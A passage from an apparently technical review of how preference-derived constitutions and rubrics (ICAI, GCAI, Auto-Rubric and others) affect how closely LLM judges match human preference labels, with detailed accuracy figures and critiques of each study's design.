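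Composition seems to matter more when a model trains on the verdicts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on scores from GPT-4o-mini. One version checked each criterion separately and computed a weighted sum:

score = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is a weight the researchers set by hand, such as 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. Training with the other version, which showed GPT-4o-mini the whole rubric and asked for a single score, produced the better model overall. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed sums brittle and hard to tune, but easier to interpret. However, they compared the two methods by how well the trained models performed, not by agreement with human labels.

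### Why small decision trees are bad at counting

A decision tree checks one principle at a time and follows a different branch for each possible vote, until it reaches a leaf that gives the verdict. A large enough tree can represent any rule, but counting votes takes an enormous one. Clifford and colleagues prove that, for an odd number d of principles, a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves to reproduce the majority vote exactly. The proof assumes that every principle applies, which is the easier case for the tree:

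1. Take any leaf that gives the verdict A. The branch leading to it must contain at least (d+1)/2 votes for A. Otherwise the unchecked votes could all be for B, and B would have the majority.
2. At most (d−1)/2 votes are then unchecked, so the leaf covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) combinations of votes.
3. A has the majority in 2^(d−1) combinations, which is half of the total. Dividing this by the number that one leaf can cover gives the minimum.

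For 29 principles the minimum is 16,384 leaves, about 20 times the number of training pairs in the larger datasets. A priority vote over 30 principles needs only 61 leaves, because the tree checks the principles in order and stops at the first one that applies. A tree small enough to read, or to avoid memorising its training data, therefore tends to resemble a priority vote.

The results fit this explanation. With ICAI+ principles, the decision tree gave the same verdict as the priority vote on 95.5% of test pairs, but matched the majority vote on only 83.7%. LightGBM can approximate a count because it adds up many trees, and it performed about as well as the majority vote. Despite its flexibility, it didn't reliably do better.

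### How much of the accuracy belongs to the judge?

With the same ICAI principles, the prompted model beat every formula. Clifford and colleagues infer that part of its accuracy comes from its own preferences. A formula uses only the votes, while a prompted model can ignore a pointless principle, interpret a vague one, and add criteria that aren't on the list.

For example, DeepSeek v3.1's 30 ICAI principles for AlpacaEval are the mostly narrow ones from the previous section, and a typical test pair received only about two votes. Majority vote matched 61.7% of the labels. When prompted with the same principles, the model matched 68.0%, the best score of the six models on that dataset with ICAI principles.

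The average accuracies also suggest that the list had less influence on the prompted model's verdicts than on the majority vote's. Between the training and test pairs, the accuracy of the majority vote with ICAI principles fell from 69.5% to 60.7%, because many of the principles had fitted quirks of the training data. The prompted model's accuracy fell only from 66.4% to 64.5%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, since the researchers had selected the principles to maximise the majority vote's training accuracy.

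This is still an inference, because the paper's results don't include the same models judging without any principles. A prompted model could also beat the formulas by applying the principles more sensibly, without using any preferences of its own. A vote records only which answer follows a principle better, so a trivial difference counts as much as a huge one, but a prompted model reads the full answers and can take the size of the difference into account.

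The text of a constitution does influence a judge, as GPT-4o's results on Findeis and colleagues' flipped AlpacaEval labels showed. With ordinary labels, however, the principles and the judge's own preferences usually favour the same answer, so their effects are hard to separate. An obvious test is to run the same judge with the extracted principles, with irrelevant principles of similar length, and with no principles.

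### Do models agree on what a principle means?

The votes also depend on which model casts them. Clifford and colleagues took ten ICAI principles from each of the six models and had all six apply the full set of 60 to the test pairs. Two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both judged it applicable, they favoured the same answer 72.2% of the time, a kappa of about 0.44. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0%, but its tables show that figure is for ICAI+ principles.) When one model voted twice, it agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, a kappa of about 0.61. The 19.5% of votes that changed are surprising, because the researchers had set the temperature to zero, which should remove most randomness.

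Agreement varied widely between pairs of models. GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with one another on 78% to 80% of votes, about as often as the average model agreed with itself. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with each of the others on 65% to 67%. Larger models may therefore interpret principles in nearly the same way, although the margins of error for single pairs range from 7 to 17 points. The rewritten principles in ICAI+ hardly helped. Vote agreement was 73.0%, and agreement on whether a principle applied fell to 80.9%, probably because the added exceptions gave the models more to interpret.

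Stronger models also disagree when the cases are hard. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, and had them judge whether answers complied with it. The scenarios were written to force a choice between two values. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.42. The findings depended heavily on how the judges' verdicts were combined. In the scenarios where the answers of the five OpenAI models diverged most, a majority of the judges faulted all five 9.7% of the time. When one judge's objection was enough, the figure rose to 49.4%.

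Agreement between judges also depends on the answers they grade. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict on 78.5% of 2,793 single-criterion checks, with a kappa of 0.53. Kappa was 0.65 on answers from the weakest of three research systems, whose failures were plain to both judges, and 0.40 on answers from the strongest. A judge comparing two good answers will therefore often face the cases where models disagree most.

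Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the rules. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and asked five open models whether answers from real chats complied with them. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree unanimously on more than half of the answers. Each model could still give the usual answer most of the time, since five judges that each independently departed from it 13% of the time would fail to be unanimous on half the cases.

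He and colleagues then had a model rewrite five ambiguous rules. One rule, which required an answer to "discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty, and inhuman or degrading treatment", became a rule that an answer must not promote or condone these things. A soup recipe arguably violates the original rule, because it opposes nothing, but it clearly complies with the new one. The average entropy of the verdicts, which is zero when they all agree, fell from 0.265 to 0.027. All the verdicts came from one model, Qwen2.5-32B, using 12 ways of interpreting a rule, such as narrowly or broadly. The result therefore shows that clearer wording leaves less room for interpretation, but not that different models will converge. In a separate test with the five models, telling them how to interpret a rule usually reduced their disagreement. He and colleagues caution that a more consistent rule may no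 longer match what its writers intended.

Models can also agree with one another and still differ from people. In all seven sets of graded-scale verdicts in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judges agreed with each other more than with the labels. Noisy labels could cause this, and so could a tendency the judges share, such as scoring everything too low. Checking a constitution by having a second model apply it would not reveal a shared tendency.

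### Testing principles with the judge that will use them

An accuracy figure for a constitution measures a particular combination of principles, vote-casting model and executor. The figure may not carry over if a developer extracts principles with one model and gives them to another, as Findeis and colleagues did when they passed constitutions written by GPT-4o to Claude models. It also may not carry over if the developer replaces the judge with a newer version, or replaces a prompted model with a vote count to make the verdicts easier to explain.

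The remedy is to test the judge that will give the verdicts, with and without the list, on human labels that were not used to extract the principles. Clifford and colleagues also suggest looking for pairs where changing the executor or the vote-casting model changes the verdict. People can then inspect those pairs and revise the principles that caused the instability. This mainly helps find vague or missing rules, since a stable verdict can still be wrong.

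Repeating the test is cheap once the labels exist. Clifford and colleagues used about 1,000 model calls for each run of a prompted executor, which costs less than a dollar at the average prices they report. Labels cost more because a developer needs thousands of labeled pairs to detect a one-point difference between two judges.

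## How much closer to human labels do extracted principles bring a judge?

The gain from extracted principles depends mostly on how often the judge disagrees with the labels without them. On the synthetic datasets from Findeis and colleagues, the principles raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement from 0% to 84% on labels that rewarded bad answers and from 38% to 87% on labels based on matters of taste, but lowered it from 100% to 92% on labels that rewarded good answers.

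The steered judge reached roughly the same score each time, but the change from steering ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 84. These scores are inflated because there were no separate test pairs. With human labels, the scores are lower but follow the same pattern.

### Labels the judge already tends to agree with

In their main experiment with human labels, Findeis and colleagues extracted five principles from 65 AlpacaEval pairs and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o wrote the constitutions, and both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged with them. For the default judges, the researchers used AlpacaEval's own prompts, choosing for each model the one with the best reported agreement with people within a price limit. They also repeated the experiment with every label flipped. The table shows the average agreement over six runs:

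| Labels | Judge | Default | With five extracted principles | With principles the judge writes itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| Ordinary | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% | 67.2% |
| Flipped | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% | 30.2% |
| Flipped | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% | 33.8% |

On ordinary labels, the constitution lowered GPT-4o's agreement by 4.1 points and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 2.6. Findeis and colleagues wanted to know whether a judge could match the default while following a list that people can read and edit. They had not expected an improvement, and they consider the results an approximate match. They suggest that the principles helped GPT-3.5 Turbo because it was less attuned to these preferences, while GPT-4o focused on the five short rules and relied less on its more detailed grasp of what people like.

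The last column of the table casts doubt on part of this explanation. It shows a baseline that Findeis and colleagues adapted from PopAlign, a method for generating training data. For each pair, the judge writes down what would make a good answer and a bad one, then chooses. It never sees human labels, yet with both models the baseline scores within 0.6 points of the constitution on ordinary labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain therefore probably didn't come from anything specific to these annotators. Working from explicit principles of any origin seems to have helped it a little and hurt GPT-4o.

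The prompts also differed in more than the principles. In the default prompt, the researchers ask GPT-4o for a ranking "from a human perspective", but the steered prompt doesn't mention human preferences. There, they tell the judge to follow the rules where they apply and otherwise to "select the output randomly". This contradicts their statement elsewhere in the paper that the steered prompt relies on the model's knowledge of human preferences to fill gaps in the constitution.

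A judge that really chose at random when no rule applied would be right on half of those pairs, while the default judge is right on 73% of all pairs. If the two did equally well on the remaining pairs, the random choices would lower accuracy by 4.1 points once about 18% of the pairs had no applicable rule. That share is plausible for a list of five principles, some of which may apply to only a tenth of the pairs. But a model told to choose at random may still follow its own preferences, so the instruction might explain anywhere from none to all of the drop. A fairer test would add the principles to the default prompt and change nothing else.

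Neither change is large enough to rely on. GPT-4o's drop of 4.1 points amounts to fewer than three of the 65 test pairs. The six runs don't add much certainty, because they seem to have used the same test pairs. Findeis and colleagues describe a new random selection for each run, but that should have given the default judge's score a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, and GPT-4o's was only 1.2.

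GPT-4o also seems to have done unusually well on those 65 pairs. In a later experiment on 324 pairs with flipped labels, the default judge matched 33.8% of the labels, which implies it would match about 66% of the original ones. AlpacaEval's developers reported 68.1% for GPT-4 Turbo with almost the same prompt. The default judge's true agreement with these annotators is probably in the high sixties, close to the steered judge's 68.5%.

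Findeis and colleagues compare their judges with chance, at 50%, but don't estimate how often annotators agree with one another on these pairs, so we can't calculate from these results what share of the gap the principles close. AlpacaEval has four labels per pair, which would make such an estimate possible.

### Labels that contradict the judge's preferences

The constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement with flipped labels from 26.9% to 66.4%, a gain too large to be noise. The principles GPT-4o writes for itself didn't help here, so the improvement must come from information in the labels.

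Results depended heavily on the list of principles, with individual runs scoring between 53.8% and 72.3%. The best list had rules that favoured simple, unengaging language and "incorrect or nonsensical logic", which a judge can apply to many kinds of question. The worst included rules about keeping entities in their original order and using more technical language, which have little to do with what makes an answer bad.

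With the same constitutions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement with the labels rose only from 35.9% to 39.5%, still well below chance. Findeis and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability to follow principles that conflict with its training. A weak judge may therefore keep choosing by its own preferences even with a good constitution.

Inverting the default judge's verdicts is a much simpler way to match flipped labels. With GPT-4o, this would have matched 72.3% of them, 5.9 points more than the steered judge did. On ordinary labels, the steered judge fell 4.1 points short of the default judge. Five principles could thus reverse GPT-4o's preferences, but on both kinds of labels they did a few points worse than the full set of preferences the model already had, inverted for the flipped labels. This fits the researchers' description of a constitution as a lossy compression of the data.

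Findeis and colleagues then repeated the flipped experiment with 324 training pairs and 324 test pairs, again over six runs. GPT-4o's agreement with the flipped labels rose from 33.8% to 61.5%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 45.8% to 54.2%. Using five times as many training pairs did not make the judge more accurate. GPT-4o's gain shrank from 39.5 to 27.7 points, mainly because the default judge started higher. Inverting the default judge's verdicts would have matched about 66% of the labels, so the steered judge again fell about 5 points short.

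Flipped labels test whether a judge's preferences can be changed at all. No real group of annotators consistently prefers nonsense, and Findeis and colleagues expect most applications to fall between the ordinary and flipped cases. The 39.5-point gain is therefore close to the most a constitution could produce, and a developer with real labels should expect much less.

#### Passing the constitution to another model

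To see whether a constitution works for a model that didn't write it, Findeis and colleagues took the flipped-label constitution that had scored best on the training pairs and gave it to two Claude models from 2024. They ran each judge four times on the 65 test pairs:

| Judge | Default | With GPT-4o's constitution | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 70.0% | 43.8 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.2% | 58.9% | 34.6 points |
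| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.9% | 59.6% | 22.7 points |

The researchers conclude that the constitution transfers well, with some loss. Both Claude models moved from well below chance to well above it. But Claude 3 Opus started slightly below GPT-4o and finished 11 points behind, so the loss is about a quarter of GPT-4o's gain. The experiment used only one constitution, and others might transfer better or worse.

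#### Comparison with a fine-tuned reward model

A developer with labelled pairs could also train a reward model on them. Findeis and colleagues tested this alternative with PairRM, a small reward model with 400 million parameters. They fine-tuned it for up to five passes over the same 65 training pairs, holding out ten to choose the best version.

On ordinary labels, fine-tuning raised PairRM from 64.6% to 69.2%, slightly above the steered GPT-4o's 68.5%. On flipped labels, it rose only from 35.4% to 38.5%, far below GPT-4o's 66.4%. With 324 training pairs, the tuned model reached 50.0% on flipped labels, compared with 61.5% for GPT-4o. (The paper also gives 46.6% for the smaller flipped experiment. That score is impossible on 65 pairs but equals 151 out of 324, so it probably comes from the larger test set.)

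The constitution's advantage is therefore that it can change strong preferences with little data. A few dozen pairs are too few to retrain a model that learned the opposite from a much larger dataset, but they are enough to write five sentences that GPT-4o will follow. When the labels agree with what the reward model already prefers, neither method clearly wins. Findeis and colleagues also say a reward model trained on extensive data might beat their method, although nobody could read its reasons.

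### Labels from particular groups and individuals

Real labels that differ from a judge's preferences often come from people with unusual tastes. PRISM records where its 1,396 annotators were born. Its creators had noticed that annotators from one region (group A) ranked the model Mistral-7B higher than other people did, and that those from another (group B) ranked Llama-2-7B lower. Findeis and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for possible reasons.

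For group A, they collected 30 pairs in which an annotator had preferred Mistral-7B to another model. For group B, they collected 80 pairs in which an annotator had rejected Llama-2-7B in favour of another model. They extracted a constitution from each set and tested both constitutions on both sets, with no separate test pairs. The averages over six runs were:

| Labels | Default | Group A's constitution | Group B's constitution |
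|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (30 pairs) | 58.3% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| Group B (80 pairs) | 57.1% | 37.9% | 61.5% |

Each constitution worked best on the labels it came from, and the wrong group's constitution was worse than none. Group A's lists mostly rewarded conciseness, and group B's often rewarded more detailed descriptions. These preferences conflict, which would explain why group A's constitution did so badly on group B's labels. Group B's own constitution gained only 4.4 points, or three to four pairs out of 80, even though the test used pairs it had been written to explain.

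The choice of pairs limits what can be learned about the groups from these gains. Mistral-7B won every pair in group A's set, so any rule that recognises Mistral's style would reproduce the labels, whatever the annotators cared about. If Mistral's answers are usually shorter, conciseness will look like group A's preference even if they chose those answers for their content. Pairs in which group A rejected Mistral-7B would be a better test, as would pairs in which people from other regions preferred it. Findeis and colleagues present the constitutions as possible explanations and warn that someone could pick convenient ones to make discriminatory statements about a group.

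They also wrote a three-principle constitution for each of two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers to their own prompts. One user had labelled nine pairs and the other twelve. The researchers again used GPT-4o, averaged six runs and tested on the same pairs. User A's constitution raised agreement with user A's labels from 83.3% to 93.1%, and user B's constitution raised agreement with user B's labels from 88.9% to 94.4%. User A's constitution lowered agreement with user B's labels from 88.9% to 79.6%, while user B's constitution left agreement with user A's labels at 83.3%.

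The gains amount to about one pair per user, and some of the principles describe individual pairs. The best constitution for user A includes a rule against unrelated commentary on exercise and another that rewards context about the word "plagiarism". The researchers had asked for highly specific rules in this experiment to bring out differences between the users. But a useful personal constitution would have to predict labels that the user gave after the researchers had written it, and a rule about plagiarism doesn't help predict user A's later preferences.

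### Labels collected for a particular purpose

Labels can also differ from a judge's preferences because the annotators had a specific task. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, for example, annotators chose the more helpful answer to ordinary requests and the less harmful answer to prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Findeis and colleagues used this data to test whether a small set of labels could stand in for a larger one. They extracted a constitution from 100 pairs of each type, then had a judge label 1,000 new pairs of each type. They used GPT-4o-mini for every step and repeated the process three times. The steered judge beat the default judge on both kinds of label. The paper plots the scores without listing them, so the size of the gain is hard to state precisely, but with 1,000 test pairs the standard error is only about 1.5 points.

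The harmless constitutions all had rules against promoting illegal actions, while the helpful ones often rewarded a helpful tone and engagement with the user. Neither worked well on the other's labels. This is expected, since the least harmful answer to a dangerous request is often a refusal, which isn't helpful.

This experiment most resembles what a developer would do and has the most convincing design of those by Findeis and colleagues, but it doesn't show that extraction was necessary. The default judge had no information about the purpose of the labels, which a developer who had collected them would know. A one-line instruction to choose the less harmful answer might have achieved much of the same gain. Extracted principles would be more valuable if they beat that instruction on unseen pairs, because they would then have captured something about the annotators that the developer didn't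 already know.

### Do better extraction methods bring the judge closer?

Henneking and Beger tested two improved versions of the original algorithm. Version 1 has only their more general prompt and their rule for picking a principle from each cluster. In version 2, they also changed how the model sees the data before it writes any principles:

1. Embed the chosen and rejected answers with three models, which capture content, writing style and sentiment.
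2. Subtract one embedding from the other, so that each pair becomes three difference vectors.
3. Cluster the vectors within each of the three types, and keep the tightest and best-separated clusters overall.
4. Pick three representative pairs from each cluster, and ask a model for principles that explain all three.

Kostolansky also clustered embedding differences, and his clusters mostly followed conversation topics. The style and sentiment models may let version 2 find other patterns. On synthetic data with known rules, at least two of the three pairs in each of the top five groups came from the same rule.

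Henneking and Beger measured how many test labels a judge reproduced with each constitution, showing it every pair in both orders and averaging the scores. As a control, they also gave it a fixed constitution of irrelevant rules, such as preferring cats to dogs:

| Labels | Training / test pairs | Irrelevant rules | Original ICAI | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rewrites based on five known principles | 100 / 50 | 62.50% | 92.00% | 94.00% | 93.00% |
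| UltraFeedback, rated by a model | 1,000 / 500 | 46.95% | 71.20% | 73.80% | 76.20% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data, labelled by people | 1,000 / 500 | 56.60% | 60.65% | 60.55% | 60.75% |

The only sizeable improvement is on UltraFeedback, where version 2 beat the original algorithm by five points. But the ratings in UltraFeedback come from a model, and Henneking and Beger kept only the clearest pairs, whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. A model judge may also match another model's ratings more easily than a person's. On the human labels, version 2 gained a tenth of a point, or half a pair out of 500. Henneking and Beger note that the two answers in this data often differ so subtly that people struggle to guess which one the annotator preferred. If so, even people may not match these labels very often, but Henneking and Beger don't measure how often they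 do.

The results also don't include a default judge. The irrelevant rules are a useful control, and the extracted principles beat them by about four points on the human labels. But the researchers had told the judge to set aside any judgement beyond the constitution, so the 56.6% it scored with irrelevant rules may be lower than its agreement with the annotators would be by default. Some or all of the four-point gain might therefore disappear in a comparison with the default judge.

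Adding UltraFeedback's ratings to the prompt that generates principles worked about as well as the new clustering method. When Henneking and Beger made this simple change, version 1's score rose from 73.8% to 76.8%. Unlike ordinary labels, the ratings show how strongly one answer was preferred. It is unclear whether this would help with human labels, since the ratings in this test came from a model.

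Henneking and Beger also tried to measure whether the algorithm recovered the five known principles. A model rated the similarity between the extracted and true constitutions from 1 to 10, giving 5.0 to the original algorithm and version 1, and 5.4 to version 2. But it gave the true constitution only 5.8 when compared with itself, so the ratings are a poor measure of how much was recovered. Adding a constitution to the prompt didn't improve a model's own answers. Llama 3.1 8B with a constitution won 46.7% of comparisons against the same model without one, with a standard error of 5.2 points.

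#### Results with newer judges

ICAI+ raised a prompted judge's average accuracy by only about one point, and the results that Clifford and colleagues list for individual models show how uneven this gain was. Each cell gives the test accuracy with 30 ICAI principles, followed by the accuracy with 30 ICAI+ principles:

| Judge | AlpacaEval (128 test pairs) | Chatbot Arena (400) | PRISM (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
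| DeepSeek v3.1 | 68.0% → 72.7% | 63.0% → 62.7% | 65.7% → 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.2% → 69.5% | 61.8% → 63.7% | 69.3% → 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 64.1% → 68.0% | 58.8% → 59.8% | 68.8% → 69.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% → 64.1% | 58.5% → 60.0% | 66.0% → 66.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4% → 67.2% | 62.3% → 61.3% | 70.3% → 69.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 60.2% → 66.4% | 58.3% → 56.2% | 69.3% → 65.5% |

All six judges improved on AlpacaEval, but they shared the same 128 test pairs, so this is weaker evidence than six independent results. On the other two datasets, half of the judges improved and half got worse. The two newest models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, got worse on both. Most of these differences are within the noise, since the standard error of a single score on 400 pairs is about 2.4 points.

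The paper includes no default judge, even in its appendices, so these 36 scores can't show whether the principles helped. Another study allows a rough comparison, but only for GPT-4o. With principles from 520 training pairs, GPT-4o matched 64.1% of AlpacaEval labels under ICAI and 68.0% under ICAI+. In Findeis and colleagues' experiments, the default GPT-4o matched 72.6% on their small test set and would have matched about 66% on the larger one. The prompts and test pairs differ, but these figures don't suggest that the constitution brought GPT-4o closer to the annotators.

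GPT-5.4-nano's results on PRISM suggest that a default baseline could be high for newer models too. Prompted with ICAI principles, the model matched 69.3% of the labels, while a majority vote of its verdicts on the same 30 principles matched 59.0%. The model's own preferences may account for much of the ten-point difference.

These datasets don't include an estimate of the highest agreement with human labels a judge could reach either. In Chatbot Arena, only the person who wrote the prompt votes on the answers, so there is no second vote to compare. The best score in the table for that dataset, 63.7%, could be close to the maximum or far below it.

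#### Debates and written reasons

Two methods from 2026 try to give the model better evidence about why an annotator chose an answer. *Democratic ICAI* has several simulated personas debate each preference, to produce more competing explanations than a single prompt yields. It then derives principles from the debates and gives them to either a prompted model or a decision tree. The paper reports that, on creative-writing preferences, this method finds a "deeper and more nuanced preference structure" than ICAI. However, a richer list of principles doesn't necessarily match more labels. The personas also have no more information about the annotator than a single prompt does, so a debate can add guesses but can't confirm any of them.

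*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) draws directly on the annotators' written reasons. In one example, a user writes, in nonsense words, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely ask for clarification, and the annotator prefers the longer one, explaining that the shorter one sounded dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. A model that saw only the label might instead infer a preference for detail.

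Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI) starts with HelpSteer2, a preference dataset in which annotators justified their choices. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each justification as one or more principles. An algorithm then groups similar principles, and GPT-4.1 summarises the most central ones in each group. GCAI scores each principle by dividing its correct votes by the number of relevant pairs plus nine. The extra nine lowers the scores of principles that apply to few pairs. For example, a principle that is right on all nine of its relevant pairs scores 50%, while one that is right on 90 out of 100 scores 83%.

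Only five of the ten principles in the final constitution come from these reasons. The other five come from a PRISM survey in which people described how AI systems should behave in general. Bell and colleagues included them because preference data rarely covers problems that current models already avoid. They couldn't score these principles against preference pairs, so they ranked them by how closely the survey statements grouped under each one agreed.

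In a survey, 51 people compared the GCAI constitution with one that the researchers extracted from HelpSteer2 using ICAI. Forty-one preferred the GCAI constitution for their own use, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Another 50 people rated individual principles without knowing the full lists and showed no significant preference for either method's principles for either purpose.

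The survey can't show whether the written reasons explain the difference. The participants gave 102 explanations for their choices, and all 70 that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured GCAI. These themes were much more common in the PRISM survey than in the HelpSteer2 justifications. Fairness, for example, appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM statements and 0.7% of the justifications. The participants may have been responding mainly to the five general principles, which ICAI could not have found.

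Bell and colleagues also trained two copies of Mistral-7B, one on each constitution. The models scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge, at 62.4% for GCAI and 62.1% for ICAI. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the GCAI model's answers and 37% of the ICAI model's. Training on a constitution extracted from everyday preferences may therefore be risky, because it may barely cover rare but serious harms.

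None of these comparisons measures whether a judge reproduces more human labels when its principles come from written reasons. A direct test would compare five principles drawn from the reasons with five drawn from the labels alone, using the same judge on unseen HelpSteer2 pairs. The complete GCAI constitution might do worse than ICAI's on that test, since rules about rare harms would seldom apply to ordinary pairs. People can prefer a constitution that predicts fewer of their choices, because they also care about situations that the pairs don't contain.

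## Do rubrics learned from human labels close more of the gap?

A judge steered by a constitution weighs all the principles in one verdict. A rubric instead lists criteria that the judge can check one at a time on a single answer, usually with a weight or a set of score levels for each. The answer with the higher total wins.

Weighting the criteria can change which answer wins. Suppose a pharmacist writes a rubric for the ibuprofen question with three criteria: the answer warns about a double dose (weight 5), explains how to space the doses (weight 3) and explains how the drugs work (weight 1). Answer A, the long explanation, earns 4 of the 9 points, or 0.44. Answer B, the short warning, earns 5, or 0.56, so B wins. With equal weights, A would win by two criteria to one.

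The pharmacist's rubric only works for this prompt. A general rubric applies the same criteria to every prompt, so its criteria have to be broad, such as "covers all parts of the question". A would probably win on that one. Gunjal and colleagues found that training with a fixed list of four generic criteria produced a weaker model than training with rubrics written for each prompt. They think the generic criteria missed what each question required.

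However, only a general rubric can be learned from preference pairs the way a constitution can. A new prompt has no labels yet, so a rubric written for it has to come from another source, such as an expert's reference answer or the knowledge of the model writing it.

### Auto-Rubric: 70 pairs, five dimensions

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, learn a general rubric from preference pairs. Their method, first released in October 2025, is also known as Auto-Rubric, and it is separate from the similarly named *Autorubric* (2026). They took the pairs from HelpSteer3, an open dataset with human labels, and used Qwen3-32B to write the criteria:

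1. Show the model one pair and its label, and have it draft a rubric that explains the choice.
2. Have a judge apply the draft to the same pair. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the model revises the rubric and tries again, up to ten times.
3. After every ten pairs, pool the new criteria with those already kept, and select a varied subset.
4. Stop when new criteria no longer add variety. This happened after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria.
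5. Organise the criteria into five dimensions, each with a few concrete checks.

The five dimensions are factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to the narrative and context. One factual accuracy check, for example, rewards an answer that states its assumptions when information is missing. The judge reads the whole rubric and gives one verdict, without adding up points. Auto-Rubric is therefore close to a long, well-organised constitution applied by a prompted model.

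Step 3 measures variety with a quantity called the coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m))

Each column of E is the embedding of one criterion, m is the number of criteria, and ε is a tolerance that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. If every embedding has length one, a single criterion scores 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises the score to 1.10, but adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80. If the set already has two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of either one lowers the score from 1.10 to 1.07, because m increases but the set covers nothing new. A negative gain of this kind in the sixth batch was the first sign that the rubric was complete.

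This formula doesn't use the labels. Unlike ICAI, Auto-Rubric tests a rubric only on the pair that produced it and then selects for variety. An eccentric criterion, like the rule about hot sauce that ICAI once proposed, would score highly on variety. Step 2 also forces the model to find a reason for every label, including mistaken ones. On HelpSteer3, 86.1% of the first-draft rubrics picked the labelled answer, and 95.8% did after nine rounds of revision. But the model had seen the label each time, so these figures measure fit to known labels, not prediction of new ones.

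Xie and colleagues tested the finished rubric on four benchmarks of paired or ranked answers: RewardBench, RewardBench2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. These are the average accuracies:

| Judge | Unaided | Five labelled examples | ICAI | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 79.3% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.0% | 80.7% | 85.6% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
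| Qwen3-235B | 87.0% | 85.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 79.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.3% | 85.2% | 87.8% | 88.9% |

Auto-Rubric helped all six judges, by 2.8 points on average. The gain is too consistent to be luck, since scores on each benchmark varied by less than half a point when Xie and colleagues repeated the whole process with five different samples of pairs. Nobody knows the human ceiling on this mixture of benchmarks, but if a perfect judge would score 100%, the rubric closed about a sixth of the gap. By contrast, putting five labelled examples in the prompt made five of the six judges worse.

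ICAI's list of principles gained 1.8 points on average, about one point less than the rubric, though it did better than the rubric on Qwen3-14B. ICAI did worse when Findeis and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval, where its principles lowered GPT-4o's agreement with ordinary labels.

Xie and colleagues also claim that their judges outperform fully trained reward models, which is true for some reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on 26 million pairs and built on Qwen3-8B, averaged 82.0%, while Qwen3-8B with the rubric averaged 84.6%. But Qwen3-8B had already reached 81.8% on its own. Another version of Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 90.9% and beat every judge in the table. The prompted judges also used five or ten votes per question on three of the four benchmarks, which takes more compute than a single pass through a reward model.

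### How much of the gain came from the annotators?

Xie and colleagues also learned a rubric from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. Across the six judges, this rubric averaged only half a point less than the one learned from human labels, and with Qwen3-14B it did a point better. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to human annotators. A handwritten prompt from another benchmark, Arena-Hard, gained about one point without using any of the pairs.

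The checks against the label in step 2 helped more on RM-Bench than on RewardBench2. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, a rubric made from a single draft per pair scored 79.8% on RewardBench2. Revising the drafts without checking them against the label raised this to 82.0%, and the full procedure reached 82.3%. On RM-Bench, unchecked revisions didn't improve the score, while checked ones raised it by two points.

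The benchmarks are also an odd choice for measuring annotators' preferences. They cover maths, code and factual questions as well as chat, and the better answer to a maths question is the correct one, whatever people like. Still, the largest gain in any part of RM-Bench was in chat, where Qwen3-32B rose from 70.4% to 77.0%, compared with gains of two to three points in maths and code. This could mean that the rubric carries some information about taste, or only that the judge became more careful.

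Unseen pairs from HelpSteer3 itself would provide a more direct test. Xie and colleagues tested each of the five dimensions separately on held-out pairs, but they don't identify the dataset. Each dimension favoured one of the answers on 72% to 98% of the pairs, and when it did, it matched the label 59% to 68% of the time. Removing any one dimension from the rubric lowered the score by 3.7 to 7.1 points. The dimensions apply far more often than most of ICAI's principles. But without the unaided judge's score on the same pairs, these figures don't show whether the rubric improved the judge.

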